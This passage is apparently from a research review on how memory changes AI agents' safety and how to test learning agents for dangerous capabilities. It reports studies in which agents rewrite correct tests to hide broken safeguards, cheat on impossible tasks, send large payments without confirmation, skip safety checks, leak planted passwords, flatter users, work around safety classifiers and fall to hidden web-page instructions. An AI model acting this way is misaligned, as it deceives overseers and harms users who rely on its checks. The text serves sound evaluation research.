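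The models in that work are now old, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer ones. (This is a different Liu from the one behind ODYSSEY, and the team overlaps with Shao's.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing unsafe with or without the histories. The other ten models behaved unsafely in 10% to 20% of cases without them and in roughly 63% to 80% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% on the customer-service cases but stayed at 0% on the financial ones.

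The newer results are also harder to attribute to memory, because ten of the 11 models already failed between 40% and 80% of the sales cases without any history. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge this time, so a difference in judging might account for some of the change.

Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, with the largest drop from 53% to 33%. But 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site were about safety, and most agents read far less about safety than that.

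### Was the memory to blame?

An agent's unsafe replies may increase because its work has become more sensitive. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages covered the 20 months up to August 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated as the emails grew more sensitive, whether or not the agent had a memory.

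To separate the two causes, the researchers kept the test questions fixed. They built a memory from the first part of a stream, froze it, and asked 40 questions without letting the agent store anything. They did this again after every 200 messages. A violation counted as caused by memory only if it met three conditions:

1. A judge found the agent's reply unsafe.
2. The same model gave a safe reply to the same question without memory.
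3. The unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved from memory.

In one case, a memory system had read two emails, one saying that an employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and the other that a second employee would receive £25,000, and had summarised the amounts as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Neither email was a problem, and no one had tried to trick the agent.

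Two of the streams came from invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 messages each. As the history grew, memory systems that searched widely through the past reached violation rates of 30% to 50% of the questions, while a system that favoured recent messages stayed at around 10% to 20%. Shuffling the messages only weakened the trend, and only for some systems, so the amount stored mattered more than the order. The researchers chose to include questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often violations would happen in an ordinary office.

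The rates also depend on a judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, that is much less accurate than its 90.6% agreement with a human annotator suggests. Both checked 855 pairs of replies for violations caused by memory. The annotator found such a violation in only 81 pairs, so always answering "no" would have produced 90.5% agreement. The judge found all 81 but wrongly flagged another 80. On the registrar's messages, fewer than a third of its flags were correct. In one case, it treated telling a student about his own grades as a leak.

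These mistakes could create an upward trend in the rates. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they can't, because they raise the rates equally at every point in the stream, but that is doubtful. Among replies that the annotator considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged about 17% of those written with memory but only 5% of those written without it. An agent with a longer history has more old material to draw on, so the judge could make the same mistake more often.

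The human annotator's labels, however, also support the main conclusion. In the same 855 pairs, the annotator found 177 unsafe replies with memory and 83 without. This comparison reflects cases where memory turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. The count of violations caused by memory leaves those cases out, so it can't be negative even if memory makes the agent safer overall.

In another experiment, the researchers planted fake passwords on a computer where the agents could read files and run commands. An agent failed if a password appeared in its replies, files or logs, so the experiment didn't need a judge. Each agent had saved a note describing an unsafe routine, and the researchers surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless work history. In all seven combinations of model and software, leaks became more common as the history grew. The unsafe note stayed the same, so the added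 history must have caused the increase, although there were only 20 tasks.

### When a reasonable request becomes a general rule

Newer models can also draw the wrong lesson from a single harmless conversation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. In one such note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

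In a new session, the user asked the agent to apply the settings for about $1.2 million in payments, which would have sent the money to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 applied the settings without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it. The researchers tested 200 simulated situations in which the agent should have checked with the user before acting.

They also had agents repair ten out-of-date software tests, one per session. The code was right and the tests were wrong, so changing the tests was the proper fix. Then they reversed the problem in 50 new cases, where a correct test had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent should have reported the fault, but it often rewrote the test to expect the faulty result. The table shows how often each model made these two mistakes with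 no memory, with a transcript of the earlier sessions, and with its own notes:

| Model | Acted without checking: no memory | Transcript | Notes | Hid a broken safeguard: no memory | Transcript | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
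| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A benchmark that scored agents on passing tests would count the hidden faults as successes, and Sonnet 5's notes would have raised its score by 79 points.

Fable 5 did much better than the others. However, in the safeguard experiment, its safety filter stopped 39% of its sessions with notes, and the researchers counted these as cases where it hid nothing. Excluding those sessions, its hiding rate was 8.7%. GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, hid 36% of the faults without memory and 96% with its notes.

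Each model faced the same tasks with and without memory, so the design isolates the effect of memory well. The transcripts usually did less harm than the notes, which suggests that much of the problem arises when an agent condenses an experience and drops the conditions that limited it. Another experiment shows that a note's effect depends on its content. After users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users had complained about lenient feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

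In some of the payment-style tasks, a user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" could well mean it as a general rule. But Liang and colleagues also used 100 situations where the agent could run a safety check itself without asking anyone. With their notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check at least 66% of the time and Opus 4.7 at least 35%, though the user had never asked them to skip it.

Reading an agent's notes won't reliably reveal the problem. A model rated 599 of the permission notes, 93% of them as broader than the user's original instruction. But even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

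The histories are much shorter than those in the office experiments. A permission note came from one session, and the test repairs took one to 15 sessions. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the faults after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after 15. Each figure comes from only six sets of notes, so one bad set could change it a lot. The software also loaded the notes automatically, whereas an agent with thousands of memories might never retrieve the harmful one.

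The researchers ran each rewritten test to see whether it still caught the fault, so the safeguard results don't depend on a judge's opinion. For the poems, the agent simply chose one. Sonnet 4.6 judged the comments on arguments, including comments it had written itself. Two judges agreed that the 40 sound arguments were sound, but both were language models, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with the scores.

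Another result shows how easily a change in ability can be mistaken for a change in tendency. ImpossibleBench sets programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. With notes from the repair sessions, Opus 4.7's cheating rate rose by 19 percentage points. But many runs hit the length limit, and the researchers counted these as honest. Among runs that finished, cheating rose only from 88% to 95%, so most of the increase seems to come from the agent finishing more often rather than being more willing to cheat. For Opus 4.8, cheating among finished runs rose from 60% to 95%, so its tendency to cheat does seem to have increased.

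### Adding safety probes to a learning test

None of this shows how often agents become less safe through ordinary use. Chen and colleagues conclude that the question is still open, and that answering it requires a stream without an attacker and a fixed set of safety probes. They propose measuring the distance between an agent's initial and later decisions on the probes. If that distance is the number of decisions that changed, an agent that starts accepting five requests it used to refuse gets the same score as one that starts refusing five it used to accept. Researchers should therefore also report which way the decisions changed.

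Researchers could add such probes to the streams they already use to measure learning. In the product-database stream, they might copy the agent at the start, after question 20 and after question 40, and ask each copy to delete a table that looks unused or to look up a named customer's home address. They would give the same requests to two controls, one copy with its accumulated state erased and another with irrelevant notes of the same length. If the probe's own environment stays the same, the answers from the copy with erased state don't depend on how far the stream has progressed, so researchers could run that control many times and reuse the results.

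To measure the effect of memory, researchers need a control run in which they remove it. In a benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, agents chose whether to save a user's claims, and later failed in 72% of cases where they had saved something and 45% where they had not. But agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway, so the difference doesn't show the effect of saving them.

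The probes should include situations where a lesson from the stream no longer applies, since these caused the failures in *The Memory Trap*. A program should check the outcome where possible, as with the planted passwords. If a model must judge, people should review a sample of the violations it reports as well as its overall agreement, or an error rate like the one in the office experiments could go unnoticed.

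Researchers should report safety and learning results from the same runs together, because a change that improves one can damage the other. One example from Chen and colleagues is SafeEvolve, a method for repairing or removing unsafe skills. After agents had learned from a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks, SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21% to 4%, but it also cut success on useful work in those sessions from 53% to 41%. This loss was hardly visible during the learning period, when success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 58%.

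## Where do test conditions differ from deployment?

Researchers decide almost everything an agent meets during a test, and a company that deploys the agent decides much less. These differences can bias a result either way. If a test makes learning easier than it will be in use, it overstates what the agent will learn, and the developer may take some unnecessary precautions. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent could pass the test and acquire the ability later. Here is how a typical task stream compares with the working life of the invented wholesaler's agent:

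| | Typical task stream | Wholesaler's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Next task | Researchers fix it in advance | Staff send whatever came up that morning |
| Feedback | A correct score after every task | A complaint three weeks later, or nothing |
| World | Goes back to the same state each time | Suppliers and software keep changing |
| Memory | Holds one agent's experience | May serve every office in the company |
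| Stored notes | No person touches them | Staff may correct or delete some |

### Who chooses the next task?

Researchers usually pick tasks that resemble one another, and some repeat the same ones. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used 97 banking tasks to test a memory system that their company sells. In each task, the agent deals with a simulated customer and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. The agent worked through all 97 tasks four times. After each failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for itself.

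With memory, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first pass and 23 on the fourth, while the same model without memory stayed at about 6. The memory was already collecting rules from other tasks during the first pass, but the agent's lead at that point could have been chance. Almost all the improvement therefore came from repeating the same tasks, although the customer's wording varied. A bank whose customers bring new problems every day should expect much less improvement, but someone who keeps returning to one dangerous task could get all of it.

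*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses assignments that are related but not repeated. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments from one job. In one ladder, the agent compares a company's chip design with a newer version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier findings. The agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and it keeps its memories and skills from ladder to ladder.

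The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 ladders, but levels it never reached count as failures. The published pass rates imply that it attempted 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. That figure may be inflated because the ladders where the agent got furthest may have been the easier ones, but 47.7% still underestimates its chance of completing an assignment. The benchmark lets evaluators avoid this problem by starting the agent at a later level and supplying the earlier work.

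Strict marking probably lowers the scores further. A submission has to meet every criterion, and a level has about 27, so a single wrong mark is enough to fail good work. The judging model's marks matched people's on 96.9% of individual criteria, but if its errors were independent, they would match on all 27 only about 42% of the time.

The 47.7% also includes a second attempt at each failed level, after feedback on which part of the work was wrong. With one attempt and no feedback, the same agent passed 42.2%. Across the 17 set-ups, the median improvement was 5.3 points. This improvement measures the benefit of feedback and a retry, not how much the agents gained from earlier ladders. The benchmark's developers note that measuring that gain would require a matched run in which the agent loses its accumulated state before each ladder.

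### How good is the feedback?

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Harness*, kept the tasks the same and varied the feedback. (Wei also led the work on Evo-Memory.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote lessons from its failures and merged them into a collection of skills. The tasks came from CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 reasoning tasks unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, and from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. These were the success rates:

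| Feedback | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| The agent judges its own work | 28.0% | 61.7% |
| Pass or fail | 29.9% | 67.3% |
| Details such as error messages | 34.0% | 67.0% |

When the agent judged its own work, it did slightly worse than it did without learning, though the difference on the software issues was only six tasks. Detailed feedback from the environment helped on both benchmarks. An agent that improves with use in a test with truthful feedback might therefore get worse for a customer who never checks its work.

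This bias is smaller for some dangerous tasks. An agent trying to break into a computer can see whether it got in, even if nobody grades its work, so assessors shouldn't assume that poor feedback from customers will keep it from learning.

Feedback in deployment can also come too late to help much. Tablan and colleagues gave their agent a verdict as soon as each conversation ended, but acknowledge that real signals can be late, missing or wrong. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a bad note may cause no trouble until much later, when the failure could have many other causes. *Live-Evo* (2026), which describes a memory system that learns from frequent feedback, says the system may be less useful where feedback is rare or subjective.

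Feedback that is consistently wrong in one direction can be worse than none. *MemEvoBench* (2026) simulates users who rate safe but inconvenient answers badly and risky shortcuts well. The agent's replies go back into its memory over three rounds, so one bad answer can influence the next. A benchmark with truthful scores leaves out this biased feedback, so it may make the agent look safer and better at learning than it will be in use.

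### Does the world change?

Many task streams restore the same environment after every task, so old lessons keep working. This overstates the value of experience in deployment, where the environment can change. The database migration in Continual Learning Bench is one exception, and *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a whole benchmark built around changes to the environment.

EvoArena turns 89 command-line tasks into chains of four or five versions, with the same goal but different details. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on the same port, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and code-submission rules change. The benchmark also has 50 chains of successive updates to real software projects, and 505 questions about users whose preferences shift over time.

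Eight models averaged 43.6% on the command-line tasks, 27.9% on the software updates and 47.3% on the preference questions. They solved every version in only 21.5% of the command-line chains. This drop would happen even if nothing changed between versions, because a chain requires four or five successes in a row, but Xu and colleagues treat it as a sign that agents struggle to keep up with change. If successes were independent, these models would complete only about 3% of the chains. They completed far more, so the difficulty of the underlying task probably mattered more than the changes between versions.

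The agent used for the command-line tasks normally has no lasting memory. Giving it a record of how the requirements had changed helped a little, raising its average to 46.0% for single versions and 27.6% for whole chains.

The software chains are less realistic in one respect, because after each step the researchers replace the agent's code with the project's real update. This keeps early mistakes from spoiling later steps, so each step fairly tests whether the agent can handle a new requirement. But a deployed agent has to build on its own code, including any mistakes, so the scores probably overstate how well it would manage a long project alone.

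*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) has agents forecast 330 real-world events while news articles from January to March 2026 arrive one day at a time. The agents learn each outcome only once the event is settled, so the feedback is accurate but slow. They also choose which questions to work on and when to move to the next day.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, finished with an accuracy of about 25%. It reached only 17.9% when no new articles arrived, so it did use the news. But it reached 31.2% when the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was known. The agent therefore did worse after following events for three months than when it started afresh. This may be because it stuck to its earlier forecasts, or because it had to divide its effort among hundreds of questions. Memory was still useful, since three models did worse when the researchers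 removed it.

Some low scores came from the agents' choices and can understate their ability, as with Voyager's self-chosen tasks. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and skipped through the rest without revising them, so the researchers added instructions to update. Qwen3.6 Plus still made forecasts for only 37% of the questions.

A replay also can't respond to the agent. This matters little for forecasting, because a forecast doesn't change the news, but an agent that sends an email can get a reply that changes its task. Goel and colleagues accept this limit because the alternative is to simulate how the world would have reacted, which could be wrong.

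### One user or many?

In most benchmarks an agent reads only notes from its own work. A company might instead connect all its agents to one memory. Tablan and colleagues tested this by freezing the notes that one model had built up from corrections and giving them to another, which could read them but not add to them. These are the success rates on the 97 banking tasks, averaged over four passes:

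| Model | No notes | Its own notes | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, and slightly better than Sonnet 5 did with no notes. The first comparison favours Sonnet 5's notes because they were complete from the start, while Mistral's own began empty. By its fourth pass, Mistral reached 24% with its own notes. Sonnet 5's notes also came from the same 97 tasks, so they would presumably help less with new ones.

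A test in which each agent learns alone can badly understate what a weaker agent could do in deployment. A company could test a cheap model by itself, find that it learns slowly, and then connect it to a memory that a much stronger model has filled. If copies of an agent share a memory, one unusual customer might also change what every other copy can do.

An agent can also inherit bad ideas. In another FutureSim experiment, every agent started with the weakest agent's forecasts. By the end, none had recovered enough to match the score for making no forecasts, although some had beaten that score when they started with their own.

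### Does anyone correct the notes?

Software alone edited the memory in the banking test, rejecting low-quality notes, merging duplicates and removing old notes. Live-Evo is stricter and accepts a new lesson only if it produces a statistically significant improvement. Its developers say this can delay the use of subtle lessons. A short test of an agent with such a rule could therefore understate how much it would eventually learn.

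On SkillsBench, skills prepared by people helped agents far more than skills the agents wrote for themselves. A test without human help may therefore understate what an agent could do for a customer who carefully maintains the agent's notes.

A test with no reviewer could overstate the danger of unsafe habits, because in deployment a person who reads a note such as "does not want to be asked for confirmation" may delete it before it does any harm. That depends on someone reading the notes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without new experiments, warns that an agent may later treat stored text as established knowledge, which turns a temporary failure into a lasting one.

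Researchers could measure the effect of review by copying an agent's memory halfway through a stream of tasks, giving a reviewer ten minutes to edit one copy, and then running the agent with each copy on the same later tasks. The time limit matters because a reviewer with a whole day for each agent would be as unrealistic as no reviewer.

### Running the actual product

Research agents often use simpler software than the products people buy. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Apple that runs benchmarks on Claude Code, Codex and an agent called Hermes without changing their code. The system has no tasks of its own.

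The system gives the agent a simulated clock that runs at normal speed while the agent is working and jumps ahead when there is nothing to do. Thirty workdays, spread over 40 calendar days, took a median of 5.9 hours of real time. The agent's software can therefore do its usual work between tasks, such as reorganising its memories at 2 a.m., which an ordinary benchmark would never trigger.

The researchers ran ten models through 346 rounds of work from MetaClaw, a personal-assistant benchmark. Some runs used only the product's own memory, and others added a separate memory system. These are the average success rates over the ten models:

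| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| The product's own | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| With Mem0 added | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| With Hindsight added | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| With GBrain added | 66.8% | not tested |

Memory always beat no memory, but an added system did worse than the product's own memory in 11 of 50 cases. Each combination had only one run, so the small differences are unreliable, but some were large. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% with Claude Code's own memory and 70% with Mem0 added. An evaluator who tested only the standard product would have missed most of what this model could gain from experience.

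Hermes has a more obvious weakness, a small built-in memory that rejects new facts once it is full. On 100 questions from LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 51% in Hermes, 74% in Hermes with Hindsight added, and 91% in Claude Code. The 51% score is accurate for customers who use Hermes unmodified, but it greatly understates what the model can do with better software.

Even in the runs without memory, the agents could search transcripts of earlier sessions. Most models rarely did, but Gemini 3.7 Flash searched them much more often, and it had the highest scores without memory, 64% in Claude Code and 73% in Hermes. The difference between its scores with and without memory therefore understates how much it benefited from earlier work.

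The choice of model can matter as much as the software. In the *Evo-Harness* experiments, learning raised the CL-Bench scores of three Claude Opus models by 3.7 to 4.5 points, but raised those of two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS, by only about 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on software issues fell from 58.0% to 55.3% when it used skills it maintained itself. The stronger Opus 4.7's score rose from 70.7% to 76.0% when Sonnet 4.5 maintained its skills. A result from an older or weaker model may therefore not show what a newer one would gain from the same memory system.

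Developers can also train a model to use its memory better. Jung and colleagues trained a small model on the first 20 days of MetaClaw and tested it on the last ten. Its scores rose by about 8 to 12 points in five of six set-ups, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant. The set-ups without an added memory system improved too, so part of the gain came from the model learning to use the product itself better.

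Thirty simulated workdays is long for a benchmark, but someone may use a product for years. A short test can understate how much an agent learns, because the agent has had little time to collect useful lessons. It can also overstate learning, because a memory that helps at first may later do harm, as Mem0's did in the experiment with repeated probes. Short tests are more clearly misleading about unsafe habits, because an agent's behaviour can worsen suddenly, as the simulated customer-service agent's did.

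### When is realism worth its cost?

Watching agents in real use would be the most realistic test, but Goel and colleagues object that live trials are slow and expensive, can be unsafe, and can't be repeated exactly with another model. It is also hard to tell what caused a change. If the wholesaler's agent gets better over six months, the cause might be its notes, staff learning to give it clearer instructions, or the developer updating the model.

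In an artificial test, researchers can change one factor and hold the rest constant. This let Wei and colleagues attribute the difference between learning and no learning to the quality of the feedback. Tablan and colleagues likewise used perfectly reliable feedback to find out whether corrections can teach an agent at all, before asking how many mistakes in the feedback it could tolerate.

To estimate how much an agent could learn, an assessor should usually test it under artificially favourable conditions, with related tasks, truthful feedback, good memory software and access to a stronger agent's notes. More realistic conditions would mostly hide ability that a determined user could bring out.

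Realistic tests are worth the extra effort when a safety argument depends on how people will use the agent. For example, a developer might argue that an agent won't learn a dangerous task because customers rarely tell it whether it has succeeded. The developer would need evidence of what customers actually tell the agent, which a test with perfect feedback or no feedback can't provide. Estimating how often ordinary use makes agents less safe also requires realistic tasks.

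A simulated month now takes about six hours to run, so there is less excuse for testing a simplified copy of an agent when the product itself is available.

Researchers can also add realism one step at a time while keeping the model and tasks the same. They could start with immediate, accurate feedback, then make one verdict in ten wrong, then delay every verdict by 20 tasks. If the agent stopped improving only when the feedback was late, the developer would know that its argument depended on customers being slow to respond. That argument would be fragile, because any customer could connect the agent to a program that checks its work immediately.

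## What can such a test add to the claim that an agent lacks a dangerous capability?

Suppose a developer says that its agent can't break into a company's network without a skilled person's help. The evidence is that the agent failed a set of practice break-ins before release. To get from those failures to the claim, the developer needs four premises:

1. The practice break-ins represent the real danger.
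2. The agent had its best chance of succeeding.
3. It failed by a comfortable margin.
4. The agent in use will not differ from the tested one in ways that matter.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. (This is a different Lee from the one behind the Minecraft planning agent.) They explain that in aviation or nuclear engineering, a safety justification largely holds until somebody changes the design. AI products are less stable, partly because they often run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. An agent that learns can also change without any update.

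The claim also has to hold after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines deployment as releasing a system to users or applying it to real tasks, which includes an agent that has been working for months.

### Where accumulated state enters the argument

Accumulated state most obviously threatens the assumption that the agent in use will not differ, but it affects the other premises too:

| Premise | What accumulated state changes | Design choices that matter |
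|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the danger | A dangerous project may take many sessions | Choice of probes, links between tasks |
| The agent had its best chance | Its best chance now includes useful notes and skills | Warm start, task order, feedback, memory software |
| It failed by a margin | Experience may use up the margin | Stateless control, partial credit, best run as well as average |
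| The agent in use will not differ | Each customer's agent builds up different state | Horizon, reset rule, repeated probes, number of runs |

If an agent becomes dangerous at a score of 80% and scores 60% from a cold start, the margin is 20 points. If experience adds 12 points, 8 are left, and if it adds 25 in the best run, the agent passes the threshold. A developer who has not measured this gain can't know whether a 20-point margin is enough.

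Giving an agent its best chance to show a capability is hard even without memory. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Memory makes testing harder because testers may also fail to give the agent helpful notes, skills or task orders.

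### What current safety frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks are AI companies' policies on how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven include an intention to avoid underestimating models' full capabilities in testing, and nine address when or how often to test.

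Inability arguments still matter in these frameworks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts that a developer's case against sabotage by its AI may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than believed. It also makes claims about safeguards, so the case doesn't rest on inability alone. An agent's notes could bear on the claim about covert capabilities, because they could carry a plan from one session to the next. The safety case that reused part of Google DeepMind's argument raised a similar doubt about memory and left it unresolved.

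A system card is a developer's account of the tests it ran on a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results from the final snapshots of the model unless it states otherwise. A snapshot specifies the model's weights but not which notes or skills the agent had. The card's table of contents has a heading for long context but none for memory, although individual tests may have given the agent a memory.

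The card also reports Anthropic's judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Because the margin is uncertain, a modest gain from experience could matter. Anthropic's policy would allow tests with memory, since its thresholds refer to "AI systems" and it doesn't fix in advance which evaluations will decide whether a system has crossed one.

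Models are usually re-tested on a schedule or as they are developed. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and in May it refined its rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between reports. Incidents can also change an assessment. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

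The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

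It is sensible to reassess risk when a report is due, after an incident, or when there is a new model or further training, but none of these triggers depends on how much work an agent has done since its last test. The simulated customer-service agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* became much less safe after 60 rounds of work. A busy agent could complete that many long before the next quarterly report.

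### Why a failure to learn is ambiguous

Now suppose the developer adds a learning test. The agent does 100 related tasks, and its score on the practice break-ins stays at zero. Perhaps it can't learn to break in, but the flat score has several other possible explanations:

| Why the score might stay flat | A control that would help rule this out |
|---|---|
| The stream taught nothing useful | Give the stream to a stronger agent and see whether it improves |
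| The memory software was poor | Put the full history, or a correct note, directly in the prompt |
| The run was too short | Run some copies for at least twice as long |
| The score was too coarse | Score partial progress and speed, and check that an agent with half the solution scores higher |
| The agent refused or held back | Count refusals, and test a version trained without safeguards |

The last row needs care because an agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to choose its own tasks might change what it explores. Testing a version without safeguards removes most ordinary refusals, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is trying.

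A positive control can address several of these explanations together. The evaluators choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and that the agent reliably learns. They run both tasks with the same memory software, number of tasks, kind of feedback and scoring method. If the agent learns the control task but makes no progress on break-ins, the memory, run length and scoring were good enough to detect at least one similar skill. If it learns neither, the test provides almost no evidence about break-ins.

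The control has to be hard enough to learn. If an agent learns the layout of a database in three tasks, that doesn't show the test would detect a skill that takes a hundred tasks to learn. The control should also require the same kind of transfer as the dangerous capability. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes repeating a near-identical task, solving a new variant of it, and applying the same structure to a different task. If the agent only has to repeat an old answer in the control, its success doesn't show that the test could detect an agent learning to attack an unfamiliar network.

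According to the same survey, a memory helps only if the system preserves a lesson, can find it, uses it and gets a better result from it. The survey proposes that the least reliable of these steps limits the whole process. To find out where learning failed, evaluators can therefore check the agent's logs for a useful note, then see whether the agent retrieved it and acted on it.

An agent's failure to find a correct note is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, since better search software could fix that failure. The evidence is stronger if the agent read a complete and correct guide, tried to follow it and still failed, because better memory software is much less likely to help.

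Evaluators should also distinguish an agent that never learned from one that learned and forgot. The survey suggests measuring the gain right after the relevant experience and again after a delay, then dividing the later gain by the earlier one. An agent that gains 20 points from a lesson but is only 4 points ahead after 50 unrelated tasks has retained 20% of its gain. Evaluators who scored it only at the end would see the 4-point gain and could easily mistake it for noise. But a user who wants help with an attack can teach the agent just beforehand, so the safety argument has to allow for the full 20-point gain.

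### How many runs are enough?

Harmless runs can't prove that an agent will never cross the danger threshold, but they can put a limit on how likely it is.

Let *p* be the chance that a run crosses the threshold at some point. The chance that *n* independent runs all stay below it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

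| Runs, none of which crosses | 95% upper limit on the chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five clean runs can't rule out a 45% chance of crossing, because an agent with that chance would still produce five clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. That doesn't make 45% the best estimate, since the agent never managed the task. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every stateful system five times, which is enough to compare averages but far too few to show that an agent lacks a dangerous capability.

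Even after 59 clean runs, the chance that a copy of the agent becomes dangerous could still be nearly 5%. Across 10,000 customers with one copy each, that would mean about 500 dangerous copies. To rule out a chance of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, evaluators would need 2,995 clean runs, and to rule out one in 10,000 they would need about 30,000. Anthropic's monitoring caught some kinds of misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. A learning test with a few dozen runs would almost certainly miss a change that rare, so an argument that the agent lacks a capability can't replace monitoring.

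This calculation has to count whole runs, not single attempts. Suppose 20 copies each attempt 50 dangerous tasks and fail them all. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.3%, while counting the 20 runs gives 14%. The smaller figure would be wrong because all 50 attempts in a run depend on the same notes, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The telecoms scores in *AgentStream* showed how much results can differ from one run to another.

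Runs that share a memory are not independent, and evaluators may learn less than expected from runs that all start with the same notes. If agents settle into lasting patterns of behaviour, as Pacchiardi and colleagues fear, every run from one set of notes could end in a harmless pattern while runs from another set end in a dangerous one. Evaluators have a better chance of finding both patterns if each run starts with separately produced notes.

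The upper limit also applies only to the kind of run that the evaluators sampled. If they shuffled the tasks, it covers agents that meet those tasks in random order, but not agents whose user picks the most helpful order. Evaluators should test helpful orders as well, but count those runs separately. A chosen run that crosses the threshold refutes the claim just as well as a random one, but a chosen run that stays below it can't count towards the 59 because it wasn't drawn at random.

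### A worked example with puzzle machines

A hypothetical test could use a harmless puzzle as a stand-in for breaking into a network. An intruder has to probe an unfamiliar system until some sequence of inputs produces a result its designers meant to prevent. In the puzzle, the agent gets a simulated box with ten switches and a display. Hidden rules link the switches, and the agent has to find a sequence of eight presses that opens the box.

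A program can generate thousands of these machines. They share a few quirks that an agent can discover, such as a switch that seems not to work until another switch resets it. The rules are invented, so no model can have learned them in training, and knowing them would not help a real attacker. The agent can see whether the box opened, much as an intruder can see whether a password worked.

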